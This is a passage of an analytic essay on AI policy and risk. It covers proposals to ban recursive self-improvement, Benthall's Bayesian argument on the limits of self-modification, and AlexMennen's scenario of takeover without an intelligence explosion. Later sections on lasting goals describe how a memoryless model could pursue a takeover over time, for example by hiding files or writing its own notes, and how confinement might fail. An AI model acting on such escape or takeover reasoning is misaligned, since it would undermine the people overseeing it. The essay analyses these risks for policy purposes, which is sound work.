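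Casar would go further and ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill. Reason notes that the broader bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

A narrow ban would need a definition more than the broad one. A loose definition would make every laboratory whose engineers use AI to write training code a lawbreaker. Under a strict definition, a prosecutor would have to show that each system in a line of successors made the next improvement larger or easier. By the time anyone could prove that, those systems might already have produced what the law was meant to prevent.

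Better measurements might help lawmakers, who could limit the share of AI progress that comes from using AI in research and development. This would be less ambiguous than a ban on "recursive self-improvement". METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If the rate doubled, the acceleration makes up half of current progress, so AI use accounts for more than a quarter. To measure this share, however, regulators would need to see how a laboratory does its research, whereas they can test a model's performance from outside.

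A ban on recursive self-improvement wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that human engineers built by ordinary methods. A limit on capability would apply, but it wouldn't restrict a machine that was still improving until the machine approached the limit, and a fast-improving machine might pass the limit between two inspections.

### How far can a machine improve by rewriting itself?

Banning recursive self-improvement makes most sense if that process is what makes AI dangerous. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) attributes to Bostrom an argument that it is. More intelligence helps with almost any goal, so a machine that can modify itself is likely to make itself more intelligent. Software is easier to improve than a brain, so the machine's intelligence grows very quickly until it can take over the world. Its goals probably differ from ours, so the takeover goes badly for us.

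Benthall observes that for this to happen, a machine needs only the skills involved in raising its own intelligence. It doesn't have to be good at nearly everything, so a machine that was hopeless at poetry and law could start the process, although it wouldn't yet be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition.

One of those skills is prediction, and Benthall argues that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by modifying itself. The argument uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing data $D$:

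$$P(H\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability that the machine assigned to the hypothesis before seeing the data. $P(D\mid H)$ is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is the overall probability of the data.

Suppose a machine is trying to predict whether a company's staff read their security logs, and its prior is 50%. The staff then respond to a harmless error within an hour. They would do that 80% of the time if they read the logs and 20% of the time if they didn't. The probability that they read the logs rises to

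$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=80\%.$$

Benthall identifies four things that could make such a prediction better:

- **Accuracy.** A machine that used a rough method and got 75% could rewrite its code to get 80%. Once the calculation is exact, it can't become any more accurate.
- **Speed.** The machine could reach 80% sooner, until its code was as fast as its hardware allowed.
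- **The prior.** A better starting estimate would help, but without evidence the machine could find one only by luck.
- **Data.** A second, independent response of the same kind would raise the probability to about 94%. There is no fixed limit to this sort of improvement, but the machine has to get the data from the world.

Benthall concludes that self-modification alone soon stops helping, and that a machine would need better data and faster hardware to keep improving. If these become harder to get as the machine advances, its growth may be steady instead of explosive. Benthall therefore wants people worried about AI to pay more attention to who can collect and store data, but admits that this reasoning is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

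I think the limits are real, but the argument doesn't show that they are near human ability. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible in realistic problems. Just 60 uncertain yes-or-no facts have about $10^{18}$ possible combinations, so any real machine has to approximate, and better approximations could keep helping for a long time. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman Go using only the rules and its own games.

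The model also assumes that the machine already has a list of hypotheses. If the fever program has never formed the concept of a carrier, it can't assign a probability to two fevers sharing one. Forming that concept improves its predictions without making its calculations more exact or giving it a lucky prior. Old data that the program had learned nothing from may become useful once it has the concept.

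Benthall's argument therefore works best against the fear that a program without outside resources could quickly become all-powerful by rewriting itself. It is less reassuring about a laboratory that keeps giving its AI new chips, experiments and data.

### Taking over without an intelligence explosion

A machine might be able to take over even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) distinguishes the skills that each would require. An explosion starts when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at creating AI, while a takeover becomes possible when AI is sufficiently better than humanity at achieving its goals in the world. If AI is relatively good at taking over and relatively bad at AI research, the takeover could come first.

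A moderately superhuman machine might find a weakness in computer networks that no person would have thought of. It might also be good enough at another kind of engineering to build machines that people couldn't compete with. It might even be able to improve itself but hold back because it didn't know how to give its successor the same goals, the problem Salib describes.

In 2017, AlexMennen supported the idea that AI could take over before an intelligence explosion, partly by saying that AI could not yet program AI well. That was true then, but AI now does a growing share of AI research, so an explosion before any takeover looks more likely than it did. A takeover could still come first. A system might be better at finding flaws in software than at choosing which large model to train next, because it can test an attack in seconds.

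If a takeover attempt came without an intelligence explosion, people would have a better chance of stopping it. The machine would have a smaller lead, so confining it might work, whereas AlexMennen thinks confinement would be close to hopeless after an explosion. There would probably be more warning, and developers would have more time to notice when a system's goals had gone wrong. Slower progress might also allow several AI systems to reach a similar level, so people could face a group of powerful machines instead of one.

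Sienicki and Sienicki consider a wider range of disasters, including harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition that leads companies to deploy unsafe systems. They represent the general problem as a gap between the capabilities of AI and society's capacity to control it:

$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

The formula can't produce a real measurement because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has a common unit for its two quantities. It still helps separate how fast AI is improving from the level it has reached. If AI improves faster than the means of controlling it, the gap between them widens. But even a constant gap may already be dangerous, and control can fail without AI surpassing people in every field.

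### Speed, level and lasting goals

The speed of improvement matters most when people need time to react. Suppose a government takes a year to write rules for a new kind of model. If laboratories produce a new generation every three months, the rules will be four generations out of date when they take effect, but if a generation takes two years, they will take effect in time. Fast self-improvement also makes it more likely that one system will get far ahead of all the others before anyone can respond.

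Other dangers depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Even with fixed weights, the finished machine could help a terrorist design a virus on its first day of use. It wouldn't need goals of its own, because the terrorist would supply them. It wouldn't have to be superintelligent either. A commenter on AlexMennen's essay points out that a fairly simple program could be enough if it helped someone produce new deadly viruses in large numbers.

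The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's testing programme is broader than its definition of superintelligence. It would test every system above the training threshold for the risk of weaponisation, deception of the system's operators and loss of control, whether or not the system was superintelligent or could modify itself.

A takeover that an AI system carries out on its own over several months also requires lasting goals. A model with fixed weights and no memory can have them, because training can leave a goal in the weights, and the model then starts every session with it. Fixed weights may even preserve a goal better than self-modification, since a machine that rewrites itself may lose its goal.

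Without memory, the model has no way to track its progress. If it hides a copy of some files on Monday, it will have no record on Tuesday of where they are. Taking away its notes would make a long plan much harder to carry out, but it wouldn't prevent harm that the model could do in one session. Nor would it stop thousands of copies from behaving in the same harmful way, since they all have the same weights. And if the model can write to any computer that it will later read from, it can make its own notes.

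People could also lose control gradually, even if progress were slow and no machine were superintelligent or had lasting goals. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might delegate decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. A city might, for example, let an AI system write its budget because the system makes slightly fewer mistakes than the staff. Twenty years later, nobody at city hall would know how to write one. The city could hire an accountant from elsewhere, but if every city, court and ministry had also handed such work to AI, there might be nobody left to hire. Neither a ban on recursive self-improvement nor a capability limit set above the level of a good accountant would prevent this.
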